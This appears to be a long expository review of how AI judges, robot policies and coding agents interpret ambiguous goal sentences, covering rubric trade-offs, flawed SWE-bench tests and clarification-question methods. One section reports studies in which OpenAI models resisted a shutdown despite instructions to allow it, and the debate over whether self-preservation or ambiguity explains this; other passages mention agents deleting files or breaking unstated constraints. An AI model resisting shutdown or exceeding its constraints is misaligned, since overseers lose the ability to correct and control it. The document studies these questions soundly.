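The rewriting procedure measures disagreement between interpreters, and He and colleagues state that it doesn't guarantee a match with the rulemaker's intent. Suppose a system rewrites "the user wants the project folder tidied" as "the user wants the old files deleted." Every judge may now reach the same verdict on every outcome, but there is still a 0.4 probability that the user wanted an archive. Like a majority vote over translations, the rewriting has removed the disagreement that would have revealed this uncertainty, but it has added no information about the user.

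Model judges can converge on one reading of a rule when experts hold two, as happened in a study of the Thai bar examination. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three qualified examiners and 26 language models grade the same 15 essay answers with the same official regulation and model answer. The examiners and the models largely agreed on ten of these answers. The other five answered a question about the authority of company directors, where a candidate could reach the right conclusion without citing the legal provision that decides the case. The regulation has no rule for grading such an answer. Two examiners gave the contested answers 6 to 8 out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

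Of the 26 models, 22 gave average scores in or near the range of the two more generous examiners. Three gave averages between that range and the strict examiner's. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, and its scores weren't consistently within that examiner's range. The models that did best on the exam themselves were no more likely to grade strictly.

This study is small, and its contested answers all concern one question, but its lesson applies fairly directly to goal sentences. If the strict examiner were the person whose goal mattered, the grades from a panel of 26 models would have shown almost no trace of her reading. Developers who choose the judge that agrees best with the average human rating would make this worse, because they would tend to reject a judge that graded as she does.

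The same problem limits a safeguard in *Judging the Judges*, which uses two different language models as judges and can exclude a response from training if their ratings on a five-point scale are too far apart. If one judge gives deletion a 5 and the other gives it a 1, deleting the old files earns no reward. This is more careful than averaging the scores. But if both judges have the same default reading and give deletion a 5, the response stays in training and the learner is rewarded for deleting files that the user may have wanted to keep.

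Judges can also agree because the rule has little effect on their verdicts. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed criteria for medical answers, so that an answer that had met a criterion should now fail it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for answers by one model and 32.2% for answers by another. When they kept the criterion and reversed the answer instead, the verdict changed in 37.7% of cases. This judge is small and old by current standards, and another small model wrote the reversed versions, so some of the reversals may have been faulty. The test is more useful than these results, because anyone can run it on a judge before studying how that judge interprets a rule.

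### When a rater can give only one answer

Researchers usually check a judging model against human ratings. They ask several people to rate each item, take the most common rating as correct, and count how often the judge matches it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method can favor the wrong judge when an item has more than one reasonable rating. When only one rating is allowed, people and models may choose differently among the reasonable ones.

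An earlier version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), sets out the calculation. Ignoring careless mistakes, let a be the share of raters who consider only "yes" reasonable, and c the share who consider both "yes" and "no" reasonable. If someone who considers both reasonable chooses "yes" with probability f, then the share of "yes" answers is

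a + f · c

Suppose an assistant moves the old files into a subfolder of the project folder, and raters have to say whether it has tidied the folder. Of these raters, 10% think only "yes" is reasonable, 30% think only "no" is reasonable, and the remaining 60% think either answer is reasonable. If the last group chooses "yes" one time in five, the total for "yes" is 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60, or 22%, so the official answer becomes "no".

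Now compare two judges, with invented figures:

| | Only "yes" reasonable | Only "no" reasonable | Both reasonable | Answers "yes" if forced to choose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 10% | 30% | 60% | 22% |
| Judge 1 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 64% |
| Judge 2 | 22% | 78% | 0% | 22% |

Judge 1 marks the same answers as reasonable that people do, but when both "yes" and "no" are reasonable, it usually answers "yes". Judge 2 never marks both answers as reasonable, but when it must choose one, its choices match people's exactly. The standard method therefore selects Judge 2. If Judge 2 is then used to estimate the share of people who would find the outcome acceptable, it gives 22%, when the true share is 70%.

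Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable. In experiments with 11 real rating tasks and 9 commercial language models, the standard method sometimes selected judges that performed as much as 31% worse than the judges their method selected. The usual gap may be much smaller, but ticking several boxes isn't much harder than ticking one, and it records the other answers a rater found reasonable, which a forced choice leaves out.

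Knowing that both answers are reasonable doesn't reveal which one the user would give. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* attributes this indeterminacy to missing context and poorly defined concepts, such as "stereotype". In either case, more ratings from other people would only show how those people would have used the sentence.

### Criteria that conflict

The user who wanted "the best way to the airport, considering price and time" named two criteria but didn't say how to weigh one against the other. Rubrics often have the same gap. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, a 2026 preprint by Pan, Xia and colleagues, uses the term *silent value completion* for a verdict that depends on a trade-off that isn't in the rubric and that the judge doesn't state.

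In their example, someone asks how to get to a campus. Response A says that walking is free and the bus is faster for longer trips. Response B makes one short recommendation. The rubric has four criteria, and the table shows two weightings that it allows:

| Criterion | A | B | Weighting 1 | Weighting 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
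| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Under weighting 1, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.30. Under weighting 2, the scores are reversed. The rubric allows both weightings and everything in between, so it doesn't determine a winner, even though nobody disputes how either response does on any criterion.

Pan and colleagues turn this into a test. Let x_k be A's score minus B's on criterion k, and let w_k be the weight of that criterion. A's overall advantage is

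U(w) = Σ w_k · x_k

The test calculates the lowest and highest values of U over all the allowed weightings. If the lowest value is above 0, the rubric supports A. If the highest is below 0, it supports B. Otherwise it supports neither. In the campus example, U ranges from −0.4 to 0.4, so the rubric supports neither. The test applies the idea behind supervaluation to comparisons, since a verdict counts only if it holds under every admissible way of making the rubric exact.

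If the rubric's author then says that naming two options and mentioning the cost must together carry at least 55% of the weight, U ranges from 0.1 to 0.4 and A wins. Because this statement is explicit, anyone can object to it. Some comparisons can be settled without one, such as that between the taxi to the airport and the slower, more expensive hired car.

To test whether judges respect this limit, Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench, which contains 4,200 pairs of short answers to simple problems. Their main experiment withheld the answers and told each judge only which answer was better on each of five criteria, or that the two were equal. It also gave the judge a complete rule for choosing a winner. An answer wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer is better on something, the judge must report that the winner is undetermined. The rule explicitly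 forbids inventing weights or counting which answer wins on more criteria.

Six open-weight models, run without a reasoning mode, answered perfectly when one response was at least as good as the other on every criterion, and when the two were equal. But on the 1,345 pairs where the criteria conflicted, they still named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time. Pan and colleagues then swapped the labels A and B to see which choices depended only on the order. In 577 cases a model chose the same response both times, and it always chose the one that won on more criteria, although the rule expressly forbade choosing on that basis.

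Reasoning almost eliminated violations of the rule. Three models with reasoning turned on judged every possible combination of results on the five criteria, and broke the rule in only 2 of the 9,720 judgments where the criteria conflicted. They also made no mistakes on the cases with a clear answer, so they weren't just calling every case undetermined.

The result was different when the rubric left the trade-offs unspecified. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier reasoning model, the actual text of 200 conflicting pairs, in both orders. With the explicit rule, the model named no winners. Without it, the model named a winner in 176 of the 400 cases, and in 119 of those (29.8% of all cases) it didn't state the premise behind its choice. It usually understood the responses, assessing all five criteria correctly in 153 of the 176 cases. The comparison is imperfect because the required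 answer format changed along with the instructions. TradeoffBench also consists of artificial problems, so we can infer little from these percentages about how often this happens in practice.

Better reasoning can fix failures to apply a rule. It can also help a judge notice that criteria conflict and say so, or find evidence of the user's priorities elsewhere in a conversation. But it can't recover a trade-off if the judge has no evidence about it. Suppose two people submit the same rubric and the same pair of responses about getting to campus. One cares most about having options and the other about brevity. The judge receives the same input from both, so however well it reasons, whichever response it picks will be wrong for one of them.

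Partial information about the weights can settle more comparisons, but less accurately. Pan and colleagues tested this on a large dataset in which people scored two chatbots on four criteria and named an overall winner. Requiring the winner to score at least as well on every criterion settled 78.0% of the comparisons, and 0.9% of those decisions were wrong. Assuming that each criterion carried between 20% and 40% of the weight raised the share settled to 80.5%, but 3.9% of the added decisions were wrong. In another dataset, they estimated each rater's weights from up to four of that person's earlier choices. This settled 110 more comparisons, but 16 of the 106 decisions they could check were wrong. For two of the 80 raters, no fixed set of weights was consistent with their earlier choices.

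Even when a trade-off is agreed, the words in the criteria remain open to interpretation. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged pairs of responses for which four human raters agreed that helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness favored different responses. Under the explicit rule it was given, it should have called all of these pairs undetermined, but it named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments. Each time, it had applied the rule correctly to its own assessment that one response was at least as good as the other on every criterion.

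People also differ from each other in this way. In the same dataset, Pan and colleagues applied the explicit rule to each rater's own scores for the three criteria and compared the result with that rater's overall preference. The two differed in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average scores of the other three raters instead, the figure rose to 28.8%. Only the source of the scores had changed, though some of the gap may arise because people who have just scored one response higher on every criterion are likely to prefer it overall. A judge that applied the rule perfectly and scored "helpful" exactly as the other raters did would still choose the response this rater liked less in more than a quarter of these comparisons.

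## Giving the sentence directly to a policy or agent

The simplest way to use "the user wants the project folder tidied" is to give it directly to the system that will do the work. A language-model agent receives the sentence with a list of files and the commands it can run, then starts running commands. GOOD's planning model acts on its top-ranked goals in much the same way. In some robots, a vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction as input and outputs the movement of the robot's arm.

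Such a system is a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action a for an observation o and a goal sentence g:

π(a | o, g)

A policy produces only actions, whereas translation produces a formula that someone can inspect and judging produces scores. If an agent deletes the old files, an observer can see that they are gone, but not whether the agent considered archiving them. Agents often write out reasoning before they act, and this may mention an interpretation of the sentence, but the actions are not guaranteed to follow from that reasoning.

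A policy's reading of the sentence can come from anything in its training or input. An agent may delete the files because most of the tidying in its training data involved deletion. It may archive them because the disk already has an archive folder from last year. Without permission to write outside the project folder, it can't archive them elsewhere, however it interprets "tidied". An administrator who changes the agent's permissions may therefore change which reading it acts on without changing the goal sentence.

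### Changing the instruction but not the scene

Before asking how a robot policy interprets an instruction, a tester has to check that the instruction affects the robot's behavior at all. This means changing the words, keeping the scene the same, and watching what the robot does.

Many of these tests use LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Leading models complete more than 90% of the tasks. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the evaluation tasks are the training tasks with the objects' starting positions shifted slightly. A policy can score well by recognizing the scene and repeating the movements that went with it in training.

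Some changes of wording can expose this and others can't:

| New instruction | Policy that follows the words | Policy that follows the scene |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same task, different words | Does the original task | Does the original task |
| Blank or nonsense | Has nothing to go on | Does the original task |
| Same scene, different object | Goes for the new object | Goes for the original object |

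In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) began by testing ten openly available models, several of them variants of OpenVLA, on reworded instructions. Rewording lowered success by 25 percentage points on average, compared with 62 points for moving the camera. Some rewordings were drastic, such as a version of "push the plate to the front of the stove" that began "propel the flat surface used for holding food". One OpenVLA variant, OpenVLA-OFT, still completed 81.5% of the reworded tasks, down from 97.1%.

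The other two tests suggest that this does not reflect a good grasp of language. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on tasks that involve putting groceries in a basket. Fei and colleagues then changed the target in both the instruction and the success criterion to another object in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the cases they examined, the robot went for the original object. When the instruction was to pick up the butter, for example, it picked up the alphabet soup. Similarly, when Zhou and colleagues replaced the salad dressing instruction with "xxx", the arm moved almost exactly as before.

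The words do matter in some scenes. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". Its modified version of the π0 model still completed 96.2% of the tasks in LIBERO's Object suite, 79.0% in Spatial and 69.4% in Long, but only 5.4% in Goal. The Goal tasks all share one arrangement of objects, so the camera images can't show which task to do. This is hard to reconcile with Fei and colleagues' report that a blank instruction significantly hurt OpenVLA-OFT only on the Long suite.

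Training data probably explains the neglect of words elsewhere. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of robot training data which found that fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique. In the extreme case, each training scene would come with only one instruction. The scene alone would then determine the right movements, so a policy π(a | o) that has no access to the instruction could fit the data as well as π(a | o, g), and training would not favor the policy that uses the words.

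Newer models may follow instructions much better, but the scores researchers usually report can't show it. On the reworded tasks in LIBERO-Plus, the model in *APT* (2026) completed 77.6% and a model tested in *RoboSeed* (2026) completed 83.9%. An OpenVLA variant had already reached 81.0% in 2025. All three scores come from rewording, the only kind of wording change a policy can handle while ignoring the instruction. *RoboSeed* cautions that its comparison doesn't demonstrate an understanding of all language variations.

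When several features coincide in training, it is harder to tell which reading of a request a robot has adopted. Suppose "the light blanket" was always thin, white and on the left during training. A tester now puts a thin navy blanket on the left and a thick white one on the right, and the robot takes the navy one. It seems to have read "light" as referring to weight, but it may just have reached to the left. The tester can swap the blankets and also ask for "the heavy blanket". If the robot takes the navy blanket on either side when asked for the light one, and the white blanket when asked for the heavy one, weight becomes a much better explanation.

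### When the tests are stricter than the text

Coding agents have to depend more on the words. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for these agents, draws its 500 problems from only 12 software projects, so recognizing the project doesn't reveal the task. The agent receives the project's code and the text of a reported issue. Hidden tests then check the agent's changes to the code. Those tests accompanied the developers' own fix, so they reflect how the developers understood the issue, and another programmer might understand the same text differently.

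For the audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced particular implementation details. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description didn't mention, and another 5.1% had other flaws. Because the audit covered only problems that o3 hadn't solved consistently, the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark could be much lower. The 82 alone make up about 16% of the benchmark.

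A test that rejects a reasonable solution may be enforcing one of several permissible readings of the text. If the request to tidy the folder were a SWE-bench problem, a test that passed only when the old files were in an archive would fail every agent that deleted them, even though the request can also be read as permitting deletion. Other tests are wrong under every reading, because they require something that no reading requires or accept something that every reading rules out.

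Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, includes pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user reported that pyreverse ignored type hints, the labels programmers add to show what kind of data a variable holds. The user's example labeled the variable `a` as `str`, and the user wanted the diagram to show "something like" `a : String`. An agent could print `String`, as in the request, or `str`, as in the code. Both readings are permissible, but a test that accepted only one would fail an agent that chose the other.

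However, the actual tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention. Someone who wants type hints in a diagram has no reason to care what the function is called, so the issue is general in this respect, like the request for a toy that could be any toy. If an agent gives its function any other name, the tests stop with an import error before they check what the diagram shows. A solution that prints `String` and one that prints `str` then fail in the same way, so the failure doesn't show how the agent read the issue.

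In a problem from sympy, a mathematics library, the description covers only one missing root in one function, but the tests come from a change that fixed this and two other issues. According to OpenAI, models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two. No reading of the description includes those two issues, so the tests for them are wrong for this description, even if they suited the original change.

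OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 82 problems have text that can reasonably be read in two ways. Its categories count tests that are stricter than the text, and many of the extra requirements may be like the function name. The 59.4% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often issues are ambiguous.

Models also sometimes pass tests whose requirements they couldn't have learned from the text. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. The model had apparently learned the developers' interpretation from its training data. The same knowledge could have led it to the wrong design if someone had posted the same issue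 about a private project and wanted something different.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks for closer review. Investigator agents then examined each project's code, partly because nearby code and conventions often resolve an ambiguity in the issue. A researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken. A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

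The flaws again differ in what they imply about how an agent read the prompt. When the tests are too strict or the prompt omits a requirement, an agent can fail with a solution that the text permits. Weak tests let incomplete solutions pass. In some tasks, the prompt contradicts the tests, so an agent that follows the text fails.

Even so, the best reported pass rate on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%. If the engineers were right that 34.1% of the tasks are broken, only 65.9% are sound, so the model with that score must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14% of the benchmark. Weak tests can't explain all of these passes, because the engineers named them as the most common flaw in only 9.4% of tasks. Unless the engineers misjudged some tasks, the model must have met requirements that its prompt omitted or contradicted. It may have inferred them from the surrounding code or memorized the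 original fix, and the pass rate doesn't show which.

### Inferring a system's goal from its behavior

People who study AI systems face the same difficulty when they try to infer what the *systems* are pursuing. In 2025, researchers disagreed about why some models had not followed an instruction to allow a shutdown.

In the post *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) reported experiments by Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI. They gave models a series of math problems and, partway through, a notice that the machine would shut down. In the initial experiments, o3 did not comply in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added the explicit instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every run, but three OpenAI models still sometimes did not. Schlatter and colleagues concluded that these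 models had disobeyed explicit instructions and were not safely interruptible. They also considered whether the models might have a drive to survive, but one of them wrote in the comments that this mostly didn't seem a good explanation.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, replied that the instructions conflicted. The models had to finish the math and also had to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing it. In a similar environment, they varied the instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times:

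| Version | Runs in which the model complied |
| --- | --- |
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown | 84% |
| The same, with precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the math | 100% |

They counted a run as compliant only if the model complied in its very next step. This is stricter than Palisade's measure, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each.

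The last version is especially informative. If a model doesn't comply when a shutdown interrupts its math, it may value its own survival, or it may have taken the math to have priority. Both explanations predict noncompliance, so observing it does little to favor either. But if the math is already finished, only a model that values its survival has a reason not to comply. A model that refused just 1% of the time would have a 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, probability of completing 1,000 runs without refusing. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't rule out a mild preference for survival that instructions can override, and they accept that resistance might reappear in a modified environment.

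Schlatter and colleagues had anticipated the objection about conflicting instructions and tried four clearer wordings. The most emphatic ended by giving the shutdown instruction priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced non-compliance, but OpenAI's models still often failed to comply. Codex-mini failed to comply in 47% of runs when told to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". Moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, made non-compliance more frequent. OpenAI trains its models to put developers' instructions above users', so if non-compliance came only from uncertainty about priority, the move should have reduced it.

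In their own environment, Rajamanoharan and Nanda also found Palisade's clearer wordings less effective than theirs. A small replication, BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, ran o4-mini 100 times with each of two wordings, using Palisade's environment and looser measure. The model failed to comply in about 15% of runs with Palisade's wording and in none with wording modeled on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's, though the true rate for the second could still be as high as 3%.

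Ambiguity explains noncompliance with the earlier wordings better than with the later ones. "Allow yourself to be shut down" could, with some strain, mean allowing it once the math is done. Adding "even if you have not completed the task" excludes that reading, so a model that still doesn't comply has failed to follow the instruction on any reading. The clearer instruction was also more forceful, so the rise in compliance from 84% to 100% could have another explanation. One commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post argued that the models do see avoiding shutdown as useful for their goals, but not as a strong enough reason to override an explicit instruction. On that account, compliance would rise even if the original instruction had been clear.

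A commenter on Palisade's post tried a different clarification, a scoring rule that specified how to trade off the two tasks. Roughly, the model would earn points for the math until a shutdown was imminent, and from then on only for the shutdown. The commenter found no non-compliance in 100 runs each of o3 and o4-mini, and one case in 100 runs of codex-mini. But the commenter had refined the wording on two of those three models and had also clarified other parts of the instructions, so the result doesn't establish that the scoring rule made the difference.

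## Finding conflicting readings and narrowing them

An observer who sees only an agent's actions often can't tell which reading of the instruction produced them. The agent is in a better position because it has the goal sentence before it acts. It can write out several readings and compare what it would do under each. If the readings conflict, it can look for evidence of which one the person meant.

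### Comparing plans before acting

For "the user wants the project folder tidied", a system could look for conflicts in four steps:

1. Write several precise versions of the sentence, such as "delete the old files" and "move the old files to an archive."
2. Ground each version separately, for example by having a planner work out what to do if that version were the whole goal. The planner should work on a copy of the files or stop at the plan.
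3. Check the outcome of each plan against every version, including the ones that didn't produce it.
4. Rank the disagreements by how much harm a wrong choice would do.

Suppose a language model writes four versions: delete the old files, erase them, archive them, and archive them in a separate folder for each year. The comparison might look like this:

| Versions | Is there a result that satisfies both? | Harm from a wrong choice |
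| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete or erase | Yes, every result that satisfies one | None |
| Archive or archive by year | Yes, archiving by year | A few minutes of sorting |
| Delete or archive | No | Possible loss of the files |

The third step is necessary because two plans can differ without conflicting. A system buying "a light blanket" might choose a thin white one if it takes "light" to mean weight and a thin cream one if it takes it to mean color. Each blanket satisfies both readings, but the system learns this only by checking each choice against the other reading. The panel of judges in He and colleagues' work compared verdicts on one outcome, whereas this procedure compares the plans that different readings would produce.

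For the fourth step, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, offer a simple score. They built a benchmark by removing pieces of information from complete task descriptions. A language model rated each piece for criticality (whether the task would fail without it) and guessability (whether an agent could infer it). Each rating was 0, 0.5 or 1, and they combined them as

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

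A system in use has no complete description of the goal, so it would have to rate guessability from its own confidence. If it assumes by default that tidying means deleting, it may rate the method of tidying as easy to guess, which would make the priority 0 however much is at stake.

Pu and colleagues also ran agents several times on each shortened task and compared the final states. If at least one run succeeded and every run ended in the same state, they called the missing information *benign*. If some runs succeeded but the final states differed, they called the task *divergent*. If every run failed, they called it *outcome-critical*, unless all the runs ended in the same state and a judging model found that this state did what the shortened text asked. They removed those tasks from the benchmark, including 18 of 233 shortened tasks from one source.

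The reason for removing these tasks was sensible. "Find me all users" is a complete task, even if it began as "find me all users between the age of 18-34". But a default reading that differs from the person's would look the same, because every run would agree on a result that fits the words but isn't what the person wanted. Running the same sentence repeatedly won't reveal the problem, so the system has to vary the sentence.

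### How much uncertainty a clarification explains

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, worked out how to measure the effect of such variations. One of their examples is the question "Who is the president of this country?" A language model writes clarifications, such as a note that "this country" refers to the US. Another model answers each clarified question, and the method averages the answers into a single distribution. If X is the original text, C the clarification and Y the output, the entropy of that distribution splits into two parts:

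H(Y | X) = I(Y; C | X) + H(Y | X, C)

I(Y; C | X) is the part of the uncertainty about the output that comes from the choice of clarification. It is large when different clarifications lead to different outputs. H(Y | X, C) is the average uncertainty that remains after a clarification.

In the folder example, let the clarifications be "delete the old files", with probability 0.6, and "archive the old files", with probability 0.4. The output is what the agent does with the files. Here are the entropies, in bits, for three imaginary agents:

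| Agent's behavior | Total | Explained by the clarification | Remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always follows the clarification | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Follows it 90% of the time | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Deletes 60% of the time, whatever the clarification | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |

The split shows whether the uncertainty comes from the sentence or from the agent, which the totals don't show because they are almost identical. Asking the user what "tidied" means would remove all the uncertainty for an agent that follows clarifications and none for an agent that ignores them.

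The split can also show that an agent defaults to one reading. If an agent always deletes the files when it receives only the word "tidied", its output has an entropy of 0. But Hou and colleagues calculate the total from the clarified versions, so the total would still be 0.97 bits if the agent archives the files when told to.

Like He and colleagues' measure of disagreement between judges, the explained part ignores differences between readings that don't affect the output. But it can be high even when the readings don't conflict. If the weight reading always led to the white blanket and the color reading to the cream one, the explained part could be as high as 1 bit, although either blanket would satisfy the user.

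### Readings missing from the samples

A more common method is to sample several answers, group those with the same meaning, and calculate the entropy over the groups, called *semantic entropy*. Grouping paraphrases only merges hypotheses, so ten sampled goal sentences that all amount to "the user wants the folder tidied" give an entropy of 0, even if "tidied" is ambiguous. Grouping plans instead of goal sentences doesn't help if the model always plans for its default reading. When the samples do fall into different groups, it may be because the model doesn't know the answer rather than because the goal is ambiguous.

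Hou and colleagues compared methods of detecting ambiguity on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which people had marked the ambiguous questions. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random ambiguous question as more ambiguous than a random clear one, so guessing scores 50%. Semantic entropy scored 54.9%, and asking the model how confident it was that a question was ambiguous scored 55.0%. Measuring the explained part of the uncertainty scored 71.7% with clarifications written by GPT-4 and 89.8% with clarifications from the dataset's human annotators. Like semantic entropy, this method groups answers by meaning, but it clarifies the question first so that different readings can produce different answers.

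The gap between 71.7% and 89.8% suggests that GPT-4 missed many readings that people had found. Some ambiguities in AmbigQA are apparent only after reading the relevant Wikipedia pages. The models in this experiment are old, and current ones probably find more. Extra samples have limited value, though, because they can't include a reading that the model never writes.

A designer can ask for deliberately different versions or use several models, but the models may share a default reading, as most of the 26 graders of the Thai bar examination seemed to. It may also help to start from the actions. A system about to permanently delete 400 files could try to describe someone who would ask for a tidy folder but object to the deletion. This might lead it to the reading in which the files are archived, even if no rewording of "tidied" does.

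### Choosing what to ask

Once a system has found a conflict, it can ask the person a question. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to choose which one. It defines a task as ambiguous if every solution the person would accept meets the stated requirements, but so do some the person wouldn't accept. One example is "Write a function to search for an item in a list." A program that meets this request could return true or false, the item's position, or all of its positions. The request is ambiguous if the person needs the position, but merely general if any of these programs would do.

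This definition assumes there is an objective fact about whether a solution meets the stated requirements. That is reasonable for "passes this test", but not for "light", because people who mean different things by the word will disagree about whether a thin navy blanket meets the requirement. The definition therefore fits ambiguity from missing requirements better than ambiguity from words with several meanings.

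Each answer to a question rules out some solutions. Let F be the set of solutions that fit so far, and F_a the subset that would remain after answer a. If all the solutions are equally probable, the expected uncertainty after the answer is

(1 / |F|) · Σ |F_a| · log₂ |F_a|

where |F| is the number of solutions in F and the sum runs over the possible answers. For a given number of answers, this is lowest when they divide the solutions equally. With 20 solutions, a yes-or-no question that splits them 10 and 10 provides 1 bit of information. A question that splits them 18 and 2 provides about 0.47 bits.

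The method samples some solutions and some questions, works out the answer each solution implies for each question, and asks the most informative question. It then adds the person's reply to the requirements and repeats. A question with more possible answers can provide more information, but Kobalczyk and colleagues point out that the extreme case would be to show the person every solution and ask which one is right.

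They tested the method on a game of Twenty Questions in which a language model had to guess one of 15 animals without knowing which animals were possible. On each turn, the model wrote five questions and listed 20 animals that fitted the answers so far. Asking the question that split these animals most evenly worked better than having the model write a single question or pick the best of its five. Weighting the 20 animals by the model's own probabilities did considerably worse than treating them as equally likely. This is a reason to be careful about taking P(z | g) from a model, which may give its default reading far too much weight.

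The method also improved program accuracy on 48 coding tasks after up to four questions. The benefit was smaller for more capable models, and the strongest model tested was GPT-4o-mini, so the benefit may be even smaller for today's models.

A question that splits the solutions evenly may miss the most serious disagreement. Suppose a system samples 20 plans for tidying the folder. Half sort the recent files by name and half by date, while 18 archive the old files and two delete them. The method would select the question about sorting, because the answer provides 1 bit of information, compared with 0.47 for the question about deletion. A system that considered the stakes would ask about deletion first. Kobalczyk and colleagues also leave open how to detect that a task is ambiguous and when to stop asking questions.

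### When agents fail to ask

Agents often don't ask about the things that matter most. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with four harnesses, the software that supplies a model's context and runs its tools. Each of the 48 tasks had a complete description and six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints (such as which data the agent could access) were ambiguous or missing. Every combination was run three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

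An agent completed a task if it did the work, and complied if it kept to the constraints in the complete description, including any that its own version omitted. Success required both. Here are some of the results, in percent:

| Version of the task | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Estimated gain in success from asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 6.6 |
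| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 24.1 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 3.1 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the gain from replies, in percentage points. They replaced the result of each run that included a question with the same system's average result on the complete description. This estimate is generous because it assumes that a reply would supply everything missing.

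The success rate of zero partly reflects the design, since the agents had tools that broke the constraints and no instruction to avoid them, but the contrast between goals and constraints is still informative. An agent that doesn't know what to produce gets stuck and may ask, while one that doesn't know a constraint can finish the job, and Huang and colleagues found that agents rarely asked in such cases. Similarly, an agent asked to tidy a folder can do so by deleting the old files, without meeting any obstacle that would prompt a question. Agents also asked far more often with one of the four harnesses, in 26.6% of runs on the incomplete versions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% with the others.

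Pu and colleagues gave agents a simulated user who could answer questions about the missing information. One set consisted of 100 tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved at least once in three attempts when given the complete description. With information missing, it solved 47% of them without asking and 78% when it could ask. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its runs on these tasks but gained the least per question. On a set of coding tasks, Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All of these models are now several generations old.

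Prompting a model to ask clarifying questions may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They instead trained a model by rewarding questions whose answers made the correct response more probable. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that excess questions in software tasks can waste the user's effort and fill the agent's context with irrelevant information.

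### Demonstrations and surroundings

A person's behavior can show which reading they meant, without the system having to ask. In *Masked IRL* (2025), Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues studied a robot arm that carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. Someone demonstrates a path and says only "stay away". The language model GPT-5 receives the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points, then looks for a clearer instruction that would explain why the two paths differ. If the demonstrated path bends around the laptop, "stay away from the laptop" explains the bend. If several clarifications fit the demonstration, the model is told to return them all.

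This is a good design because it keeps more than one reading when the evidence doesn't show which is right. In simulated tests with six simple preferences, however, only 76.4% of the lists included the right clarification, and no later step could restore it when it was missing. The lists contained 1.12 clarifications on average, so most had just one.

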